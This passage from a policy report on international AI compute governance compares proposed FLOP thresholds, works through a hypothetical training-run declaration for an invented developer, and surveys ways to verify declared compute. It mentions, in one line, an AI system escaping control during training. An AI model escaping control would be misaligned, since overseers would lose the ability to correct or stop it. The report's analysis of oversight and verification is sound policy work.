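| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
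| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Renting the chips for a training run costs a little over $1 million at the lowest proposed ban threshold and over $1 billion at the highest. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the total that *A Narrow Path* would allow and 500 times what Scher and colleagues would allow.

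Limits on a cluster's speed can matter more than limits on total training compute. *A Narrow Path* limits clusters to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so few developers would get near the limit on the total. The cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 already exceeded 10^19 FLOP/s. Aguirre allows ten times that speed, so a cluster at his limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months at full speed.

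Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that training methods will keep improving before any agreement takes effect, so a given number of FLOP will produce a more capable model by then. Both arguments are reasonable if the aim is to stop dangerous training. They matter much less for deciding which runs to report, because a misplaced reporting threshold leads to some extra paperwork if it is a little too low, or some missing information if it is too high.

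The proposals overlap more on record-keeping than on bans. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, seven of the eight include a register of where chips are, and five include reports on how much compute is in use. Two of them start licensing at 10^25 FLOP, which is also the European reporting threshold. Officials could adopt these parts without deciding whether a ban should start at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

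### Reporting without a cap

A reporting annex requires governments to agree on how to count compute and who may see the result. Agreeing on who may see it is hard, but an annex still requires less than a cap, for which governments must agree on how dangerous AI is and then tell their most valuable companies to stop.

Counting errors also matter much less when nothing is banned. The European rules tolerate an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a declared total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The parties would have to argue about whether that run was legal if there were a ban at 10^25, but under a reporting rule they would record a range and perhaps ask a question.

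Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which a reporting stage comes before their ban. Each year the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and size of their data centres. They would also notify each other before major training runs above an agreed size. Other countries could then join using standardised forms. The list is broader than a compute declaration, but it doesn't explicitly include the total compute used in a finished training run, so an annex would have to add that.

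A government that opposes limits on AI has good reason to refuse even a harmless-looking reporting form if its promoters openly describe it as stage two of six on the way to a ban. An accurate count is useful whatever governments decide later, but that argument probably wouldn't reassure a White House that has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". A reporting annex would be more likely to win support if it contained no limit on training and no mechanism for adding one.

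### The form, field by field

The table below shows a possible declaration, filled in for Alder, an invented Irish developer that trains a model named Kestrel on 60,000 rented H100s between 3 March and 30 June 2027. The declaration would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because any developer that sells in Europe already has to calculate a model's total training compute at that level.

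| Field | Alder's entry | Does existing law collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alder Ltd, Dublin, no partners | Yes, in the EU notice and the Illinois statement |
| Run identifier | EU-2027-0014 | No |
| Sites and chips | 40,000 H100s in Ohio and 20,000 in Norway, 120 days, 173 million chip-hours | Chip-days only, from signatories of the EU code and on request |
| Compute by activity | Five lines, and a link to a teacher model's declaration | No, the EU notice asks for a total |
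| Counting rule | EU guidelines, July 2025 text | Not as a field |
| Method | Design formula for pre-training, job logs for most of the rest | Yes, in the EU notice |
| Total and range | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, between 2.0 and 2.4 | The total, without a range |
| Status | Completed, replaces a forecast of 1.9 × 10^26 | The EU notice is often a forecast, with no duty to correct it |
| Confidentiality class | Name public, total for partner regulators, sites for the home regulator | The EU protects its files as a whole, and the code's form sorts fields by reader |

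About half of this is new, but most of the new fields cover information the developer already has. For example, Alder has to know where the 60,000 chips are in order to rent them.

The developer field is harder to define when two companies train a model together. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't divide the work and each report a small share. The form should do the same and ask for each partner's name.

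A run identifier would do more than any other new field to make an international exchange useful. Alder would get the number from its home regulator before training and pass it to the companies in Ohio and Norway that own the chips. Each company would include the number in its report so that an official could add the reports together. Officials could then catch a developer that spreads one run over three countries and stays below the threshold in each, provided the developer had asked for a number. To cover developers that hadn't, chip owners would also have to report large unnumbered jobs, at a threshold well below 10^25. *Article VII* of the book's treaty would similarly have operators of chip clusters declare what their chips are doing.

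Separate classes of confidentiality would let a government share its total compute without revealing the sites. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent from arms control, the START I treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union put the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a separate classified agreement. Some states would overuse the most secret class, but the form could limit this by requiring governments to give a reason for each field they withhold.

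### Five lines instead of one

Alder breaks its compute down as follows.

| Activity | FLOP | Margin of error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5% | 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 | 10% | Job logs |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 4 × 10^25 | 25% | Number of tokens generated |
| Discarded branches | 2 × 10^25 | 10% | Job logs |
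| Recomputation | 2 × 10^25 | 10% | Job logs |
| **All operations** | **2.6 × 10^26** | | |

The first three lines add up to the declared total of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP under the European rule. If all three errors went the same way, the total would be off by 2.2 × 10^25, which gives the range of 2.0 to 2.4 × 10^26. Alder's other model, a teacher called Merlin, took 10^26 FLOP and has its own declaration. A country that counts the whole project can add Merlin and the last two lines to get 3.6 × 10^26, while a country that leaves out synthetic data gets 1.8 × 10^26. Because each country can apply its own counting rule, the exchange can begin before they agree on the right one.

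The breakdown would also be the hardest part to fill in accurately. If Alder had bought $5 million worth of another company's model outputs instead of generating its own, it wouldn't know how much compute the seller had used. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate this from context and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. At $2.35 an hour, $5 million rents about 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because the price includes the seller's profit. An estimate this rough is tolerable when the purchased outputs make up 2% of the total, but it would be worrying if they made up half.

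Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish templates and tolerable margins of error, which would help most with estimates like this. The shared part of the form should still be short. Casper and colleagues also want a description of each activity and its purpose, but this could reveal a developer's methods to a foreign government. The home regulator can keep that description on file instead of sharing it.

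### Four legal vehicles

The same form could become law in several ways. The table compares four of them, and the entries on membership are necessarily guesses.

| Vehicle | Speed of revision | Binding force | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding annex to a treaty | From a month to many years, depending on the amendment clause | Strong, for every party | Few at first, and probably not the United States |
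| Optional protocol | Slow to negotiate, then as fast as its own rules allow | Strong, for those that join | The EU and some allies |
| Technical standard that laws refer to | Often years, though a small expert body could be faster | None until a law or contract requires it | Broad, including American and Chinese experts |
| Mutual recognition of national filings | Fast, because each regulator changes its own form | Weak, because either side can stop | The EU first, then anyone who collects totals |

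Treaties take a long time to negotiate, even when they contain no numerical thresholds. The Council of Europe began the process for its AI convention, which countries outside Europe can join, in spring 2022 and negotiated for roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they become 25 times as large in two years, so a threshold set in the first draft would be badly out of date by the time the treaty was signed.

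A technical standard avoids much of the diplomacy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee on AI. ISO allows one member body per country, and the United States and China both have one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion by Kristina Fort that AI safety institutes write standards themselves, which would be quicker but would probably carry less authority. That trade-off seems acceptable for a counting rule, because the institutes employ people who know how training works and ISO could adopt their text later.

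Mutual recognition means that one regulator accepts a filing made to another. Alder would send its declaration to Brussels, and a Korean official would accept a copy instead of demanding a new one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses the same idea for safety tests. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so it would have to rely on foreign colleagues to test the rest. Regulators have few compute totals to recognise yet, because among the main AI laws only the European one clearly collects them. Once a second regulator starts collecting them, the two could exchange filings under a confidentiality arrangement without waiting for a treaty.

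Some researchers doubt that governments can agree on any AI treaty soon. The review cites several who prefer to strengthen existing bodies and non-binding codes, because the United States, China and the EU regulate AI differently and ratification is slow. These are good reasons to start with a standard and mutual recognition, but weaker reasons never to write a protocol, since a regulator can't compel a foreign government to keep sending figures that have become embarrassing.

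A sensible combination would be a short protocol with the duty to exchange declarations and the rules on secrecy, an annex that lists the fields, and a separate standard for counting. The annex would name an edition of the standard, and each declaration would state the edition it used. If a later edition counted recomputation, an official could use the existing lines to raise Kestrel's total from 2.2 to 2.4 × 10^26, and Alder wouldn't have to file again.

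### Changing an annex without a new ratification

When a country ratifies a treaty, its parliament can accept in advance that certain technical details will change by a simpler procedure, without another domestic vote. The treaty has to say which details qualify and who decides on the changes.

One common method treats silence as consent. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from administrative and technical changes. If its executive council recommends a technical change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of the approval. A single objection sends the matter to a conference of all the parties. The procedure takes about a year when nobody objects. The parties took 22 years to change their list of chemicals mostly because they lacked a reason or the will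 to change it, rather than because the procedure was slow.

The main treaty on safety at sea makes changes harder to block. Most technical changes take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A compute annex could use shares of AI chips instead of tonnage. That would keep states without frontier developers from rewriting the rules for states that have them, but it would probably let the United States block changes alone.

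Scher and colleagues choose the fastest method. The head of their proposed technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases by about 14% in 30 days, so the rules could keep up with that growth.

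The faster process gives other states little control. In the same draft, the two council members can amend even the main articles, and their agreement binds every party. France or Japan could recommend a change but not stop one. A state that objected could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would then have to ship its large chip clusters abroad or disable them. Scher and colleagues think the draft should reflect who has the power. That is reasonable for an emergency, but it would be a strange way to manage a reporting form, and middle powers would have little reason to sign.

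Treating silence as consent seems the best default for changes to a reporting annex, with a shorter period than in the chemical treaty. Ninety days for objections and another 90 for developers to adjust their records would allow an update every six months. That roughly matches the schedule Casper and colleagues propose, in which regulators revisit thresholds and accounting standards quarterly or twice a year. The fast procedure should cover the counting rule, the conversion of chips into H100-equivalents, the thresholds and the layout of the form. It shouldn't cover who may see a declaration or what they may use it for, because no government will hand over its developers' plans if a later vote could open the files to others.

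Domestic law can still delay updates to the annex, because some legislatures, such as California's, would first have to pass a new statute. A country could therefore accept an updated annex on time but have no legal power to collect the new field. The protocol could let a country in this position report under the previous edition for a fixed period, perhaps a year, as long as it says so on the form.

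### What governments have been willing to discuss

As of early December 2026, no government is known to be negotiating a compute annex. Existing talks cover related subjects, and a few of them could lead to such an annex.

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, and American officials expect to discuss how to test models before release. This falls somewhere between the first two stages of Scher and colleagues' scenario, which puts limited declarations about chips in stage one and communication channels between the two governments in stage two. Neither government is known to have agreed to the declarations. The incident channel and the talks on testing would both work better with part of the form. If an AI system escapes control during training, the government reporting it has to identify the system, and a run identifier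 would do that without revealing much. Shared testing practices also need a rule about which models to test, and a compute threshold is the obvious first candidate. Neither government has publicly proposed either step. The agreement reported from the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen concerned military decisions instead.

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, open to every member state. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urges it to produce a "single, structured framework instrument with annexes" instead of another declaration of principles. A compute form would need almost exactly that legal structure, and the paper lists compute among the capabilities concentrated in few hands. However, this is advice from a university centre, and no draft annex on compute is known to have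 come out of the Dialogue so far. Debates about recomputation would also be slow in a forum of more than 190 states.

Most of the developers are based outside the countries whose governments want binding rules. The EU and the countries that called for mandatory testing in September could still adopt a common form within a year or two if they passed the domestic laws needed to collect the information. Many of the declarations would then come from American companies that sell in their markets, as they already do in Europe, so the exchange could include a good deal of information about frontier training even if the United States didn't sign. It would leave out models that those companies don't offer in these markets, and probably most Chinese models.

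## How could a declaration be checked?

Inspectors could already check whether a country's declared chips are where it says they are. Checking what those chips computed is much harder, because most of the technical methods need years of research. Finding chips that a government has hidden could become impossible if compute thresholds fall far enough. Reported compute figures now go largely unchecked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

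### True declarations and complete ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the task into two tests. The first is whether the declared uses of AI chips are true, and the second is whether there are large undeclared uses. These tests correspond to correctness and completeness, and the paper adapts the framework from the IAEA's approach to nuclear material.

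Alder, the hypothetical developer that trained Kestrel on 60,000 H100s, could cheat in three ways. It could give a false account of Kestrel's training, train a second model on the same chips without declaring it, or train one at a secret site. A checker (an inspectorate or another government) needs a way to detect all three, because a cheat will choose the one least likely to be caught. For example, if the checker has a 95% chance of exposing a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, a rational cheat would build the secret site.

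Baker and colleagues consider only jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would intrude on many more computer owners, and small violations could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

### Re-running part of a training run

To repeat all of Kestrel's training, a checker would need about as much computing power as Alder used. It can repeat small, randomly chosen parts instead. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. Starting from one genuine checkpoint, with the right code and data, the computer should arrive at something very close to the next one. The check could work like this:

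1. Before training, Alder and the checker fix the model's starting values and the order of the training data by a random procedure that neither controls.
2. During training, Alder saves checkpoints and sends the checker a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file, but any change to the file would change the hash.
3. After training, the checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
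4. Alder loads those checkpoints, with the code and data used between them, onto a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have secured. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster repeats the training between each pair, counts the operations and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. The checker learns only whether the results match and how many operations they took.

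Suppose Alder saves 10,000 checkpoints during pre-training, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each stretch between checkpoints then takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeating 50 stretches takes 0.5% of the original computation, or about 18 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The probability of catching at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of stretches that are false and k is the number the checker repeats. With 50 repeats, the checker has a 92% chance of catching Alder if 5% of the stretches are false, but only 39% if 1% are. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same formula to show that 3,200 checks would detect false records with 96% probability even if only one record in a thousand were false. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many records there are.

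Storage limits how many checkpoints Alder can practically keep. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of Kestrel's 500 billion parameters fills a terabyte, so 10,000 checkpoints would need at least 10,000 terabytes. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints would need a tenth of that, but the stretches of training between them would be ten times as long, so the same 50 repeats would take about six months.

A match shows that the records are consistent, but a dishonest developer might fabricate consistent records of training that never happened. The random starting values and data order make this harder. The checker can also test whether each checkpoint shows signs of memorizing the data supposedly used just before it was saved, as real checkpoints do. Baker and colleagues report some experimental support for these defences, but the experiments are few and someone could invent a new kind of forgery.

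Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together accounted for 6 × 10^25 of Kestrel's FLOP, and the checker would need other tests for part of that work.

An honest developer may also fail to reproduce its own results exactly, because AI chips often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation with little overhead when running a finished model. For training, the checker would probably have to accept small differences. In experiments so far, these seem minor compared with the signs of cheating.

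A cheat might want to overstate the computation used in a declared run as well as understate it. If Alder claims that Kestrel took more computation than it did, chip time spent on something else appears to have been spent on Kestrel. The operation count in step 5 limits this, but the checker also has to look for padding, such as unnecessary calculations in the code.

### What chips, cables and power meters could add

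Evidence from the hardware would be much harder to fake afterwards, and AI chips could produce some of it themselves. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job. Some recent chips also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without revealing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing.

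Baker and colleagues expect current versions of these security features to be hackable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Hardware flaws often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track FLOP. These would be a cheap source of figures from a cooperative company, but their designers meant them for debugging, and a government that controlled the chips could probably tamper with them.

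Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies data passing between machines. If Alder declared one large training run but the traffic looked like several smaller ones, the checker could ask why. A single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record random samples. Nobody has worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

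Cankaya and colleagues propose putting the tap at the edge of the data centre, where it would hash all data entering or leaving. Passive splitters in the fibre-optic cable would let the owner confirm that the device sends the checker only hashes. The checker could later choose a hash and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility. The device wouldn't stop Alder from secretly training a model, but it would make it hard to get the model out of the building undetected. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they focus on sites that answer customers' queries, whose traffic differs from a training site's.

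Power meters are simpler, but they don't reveal the data or the program. They can show that chips were busy when the owner said they were idle, or that a job used far more electricity than it should have. Ansari cites classifiers that used power and other measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner trying to disguise the work.

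### Confirming a figure without seeing the model

Alder would never send Kestrel's parameters to a foreign inspector, and its government might not allow it to. A workable check therefore has to answer a narrow question and reveal little else.

| What the checker wants to know | What it could receive | What the check might still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | A count and a sample of serial numbers | The site's location and capacity |
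| Has the developer altered its records since training? | Hashes | When it saved the records, and how many |
| Did training happen as declared? | Match or no match, and an operation count | Very little, if the trusted cluster is secure |
| Were the chips doing anything else? | The share of chip time that declared jobs explain | When the site is busy |
| Do employees recognise the declared total? | Yes or no | Anything else an employee lets slip |

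The trusted cluster has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The checker supplies and guards the chips, so it knows the test is genuine. Alder's side controls the room, inspects whatever leaves and watches the operators. It might also shield the room against radio signals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar idea, a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together.

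A checker with more freedom to investigate may also learn more confidential information. A fixed program that returns only "pass" or "fail" leaks almost nothing, but its programmers must anticipate every way of cheating. A human inspector can follow up on anything odd, but she will remember what she saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, since their operators could erase the systems' memory afterwards. For now, it is unclear whether anyone would trust AI inspectors.

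Keeping the records is itself risky. Checking how a developer used a finished model may require customers' questions, including medical or classified ones, and some companies promise certain customers not to store their data at all. Training records are less of a problem because developers already have reasons to keep them.

### Adding up the chip time

Even if Alder's account of Kestrel is true, Alder might also have trained something else on the same chips. A checker can look for this with compute accounting, which compares the work that declared jobs required with the work the chips could have done. A company's own report on how it divides its compute could supply the list of jobs, but the checker would still have to confirm the chip time.

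The difficulty is utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can vary from below 1% to around 90%. At full speed, Alder's 60,000 H100s could have performed 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. Alder's breakdown adds up to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, including discarded branches and recomputation, which implies utilisation of about 42%. If the checker thinks a competent developer could have reached 50%, they would calculate that the chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That leaves about 5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is five times the European threshold.

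Alder may have written less efficient code than the checker expected. But if Alder had reached 50% efficiency and claimed 42%, it could have used the difference to train an undeclared model. The higher the efficiency a checker assumes, the more likely it is to accuse honest companies and the less likely it is to miss cheats.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to narrow the gap. The checker could estimate the best efficiency that each kind of job can achieve and offer to help slower developers reach it. It could estimate operations from the chips' power use. Or it could compare each declared job with the pattern of power and data traffic that such a job normally produces. Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems with all three. Power use, for instance, also depends on the number format, the chip's temperature and how much data it moves.

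Power meters also register recomputation, which Kestrel's declared total leaves out, so the checker would need the separate line for it in Alder's breakdown.

### What a missing 5% could hide

Even if a country accounts for 95% of its chip time, the remaining 5% can be very large. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, assuming 40% utilisation of its 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 98,000 H100-months of 30 days each.

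A state with one million H100-equivalents has 12 million chip-months a year. If it accounts for 95% of them, the remaining 600,000 are enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 980,000 chip-months, so 600,000 would cover only 60% of it.

| Chip time accounted for | Chip-months left over in a year | Possible runs of 10^26 FLOP | Possible runs of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
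| 90% | 1,200,000 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 600,000 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 120,000 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 99.5% | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

To rule out a single undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, the state would have to account for more than 99.2% of its chip time. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, 92% would be enough. But a cheat with constant use of 5% of the chips could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 20 months, so the checker would have to carry unaccounted chip time over from one year to the next.

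These figures depend on utilisation and on the number of chips. At the 57% utilisation implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 68,000 chip-months, and the missing 5% would be enough for almost nine such runs. If the state had ten million H100-equivalents, 5% would be enough for six runs of 10^27 FLOP. A rule that sets one percentage for every country would therefore be far too lenient on the countries with the most chips. Checkers should report the number of missing chip-months instead of a percentage.

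The table gives the most training that the missing time could hide. If that time consists of short gaps on thousands of separate machines, much of it would be useless for training. Idle chips can also account for a large part of it. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company left 7% of its capacity idle, so it would exceed the 5% margin unless meters confirmed that those chips were idle.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

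Compute accounting can only cover chips the checker knows about. With a chip register, inspectors can visit a random sample of the listed sites and check serial numbers against the register. Supply-chain records help show whether the register is complete. One company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so a checker could compare factory output with the number of chips that owners have registered or destroyed.

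*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because a covert data centre may be hard to spot and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might confirm their own location by replying to servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

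Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100 and someone gathered them in one place, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

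Satellites can find large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss those that use less than about 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of such sites and how long each would take to train a model at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
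|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, much like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 81 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 81 years | 810 years |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single study. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin, and say that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could conceal a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could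 complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Electricity records are also ambiguous, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. An older estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. As the threshold falls, the checker has to examine many more buildings, with fewer clues about each.

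This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a control system. They divide control into monitoring known chips, ensuring new chips are registered, and finding chips that are already hidden. A lower threshold makes the first two more expensive, but the checker still knows which chips or factories to watch. To find a hidden site, the checker needs some outward sign, and a site the size of a shipping container may not have one. A treaty that banned training above 10^24 FLOP would face this problem immediately, since 100 chips could reach the limit in ten months.

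Their ranking suits a treaty with strong enforcement powers better than a reporting agreement. They are confident about known chips partly because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole facility, a right that a reporting agreement would presumably give nobody. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, undeclared work at declared sites may therefore be the more urgent weakness. A secret site with 50,000 H100s would use about 50 MW and probably be visible from space, unless its owner had made a great effort to hide it. In the declared data centres of a state with a million H100s, the same number of chips would make up the 5% left unaccounted for.

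### Asking the people who would know

Large AI projects involve so many people that secrets are hard to keep. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, according to counts by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build data centres, maintain them or deliver the chips. Any of them might notice a false declaration or a secret site.

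A whistleblower programme would have to protect employees from their own government as well as their employer. An anonymous website is little help to an engineer whose computer the state monitors. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the checker has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. An employee could use a supervised computer to read the declared figures for her own work and say whether they were right. An engineer who knew that Kestrel had trained for six months could contradict a declaration of four months without revealing any code.

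Paying whistleblowers may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them $600 million in 2023. Awards are 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips, which implies fines of at least $2 billion.

Interviews may also expose people who are trying to protect the secret, because they have to keep their stories consistent. But a government could confine the secret to a few loyal people and prepare them well. Cheating may also require fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how effective both methods would be, while Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective.

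National intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the other government's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations this way. But smaller countries would have to trust what a larger one chose to tell them, and an agency that made an accusation might refuse to explain how it knew.

### What is ready now

The methods that are ready now depend mostly on people and paperwork. Most methods that could confirm a FLOP total without anyone having to trust the developer still need research.

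| Method | State of readiness | Whose assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers' billing records | Usable now, but they miss companies that run their own chips | Ansari |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
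| Partial re-running | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for forged records | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need suitable devices and reliable ways to interpret the data | Baker and colleagues |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | One version could take less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-resistant FLOP counters inside chips | Need 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to become widespread | Ansari |

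The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about the hardware methods. At one extreme, some thought rivals could have a working system in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while at the other, some thought it impossible. Funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors that attach to AI chips, which is less than 4% of the cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

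Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods in their catalogue need years of research, but they think governments could verify many agreements soon if they had to, because access can often replace technology. An inspector who is allowed to enter a data centre, count the chips and question the staff has less need for a tamper-proof counter. This is plausible between allies, but for the United States and China, agreeing on such access may be as hard as developing the technology.

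Ansari would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent tampering, as IAEA seals do for nuclear material. This is more realistic than prevention, and it would suit a reporting agreement, where the usual response to a broken seal would be to ask for an explanation. But even this standard requires work on chips that manufacturers haven't yet designed. If they began in early 2027, FLOP counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to get the counters into every chip.

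## What can be verified and enforced when parties adopt only some of the rules?

When parties accept only some of the rules, governments can often check that a declared figure is roughly right, but they usually can't tell whether a party has left something out. Enforcement is also harder, because penalizing a false declaration requires evidence, and the best evidence comes from chip registers and inspections, the measures that states have the most reason to decline.

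### How the modules depend on one another

A reporting regime has five main modules: a counting rule, model declarations, a chip register, inspections, and consequences for breaking the rules. This division and the three-state case below are original to this report.

| Module | What it provides by itself | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | A common meaning for any total that someone reports | Nothing |
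| Model declaration | The developer's own account of a training run | The counting rule to compare totals, inspection to test them, and the register to look for undeclared runs |
| Chip register | The number of chips, who owns or rents them, and the most they could compute | Declarations to show what the chips did, and the counting rule to decide whether a model crossed a threshold |
| Inspection | Evidence from particular sites | The register to choose sites, and declarations to test |
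| Consequences | A reason to comply | A clear duty, and proof that someone broke it |

Suppose a state declares a single model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps no chip register. A foreign regulator could check the figure against the compute provider's records without seeing the model's design or data, as Heim and Koessler point out. But the regulator couldn't confirm that the declaration is complete, because without a list of the country's other chips it can't rule out a second model. A forum post, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, cites earlier research that makes the same point and proposes an international non-profit body to register AI chips and their owners.

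A chip register without declarations of training runs doesn't show how the chips were used. If it lists 50,000 H100s in one building, officials know that a large training run was possible there, but the chips may have been used all year to run existing models for customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents reports of large compute use as a complement to knowing how many chips exist and who owns them.

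Even a register and a declaration together may not settle whether a model crossed a threshold. Suppose a company's chips performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it declares only 8 × 10^25 because it leaves out synthetic data and discarded branches. Without a shared counting rule, nobody can say that the figure is wrong. The register is more useful for showing that a model didn't cross a threshold. A state with only 1,000 H100s couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP in a year even if every chip ran continuously at its full 8-bit speed.

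Consequences can sometimes work with little support from the other modules. A government doesn't need inspectors to notice that a company has released a frontier model without filing a report, but it needs much more to detect a false figure. The counting rule is the only module that depends on no other, and a state that already collects compute totals domestically can start using it immediately.

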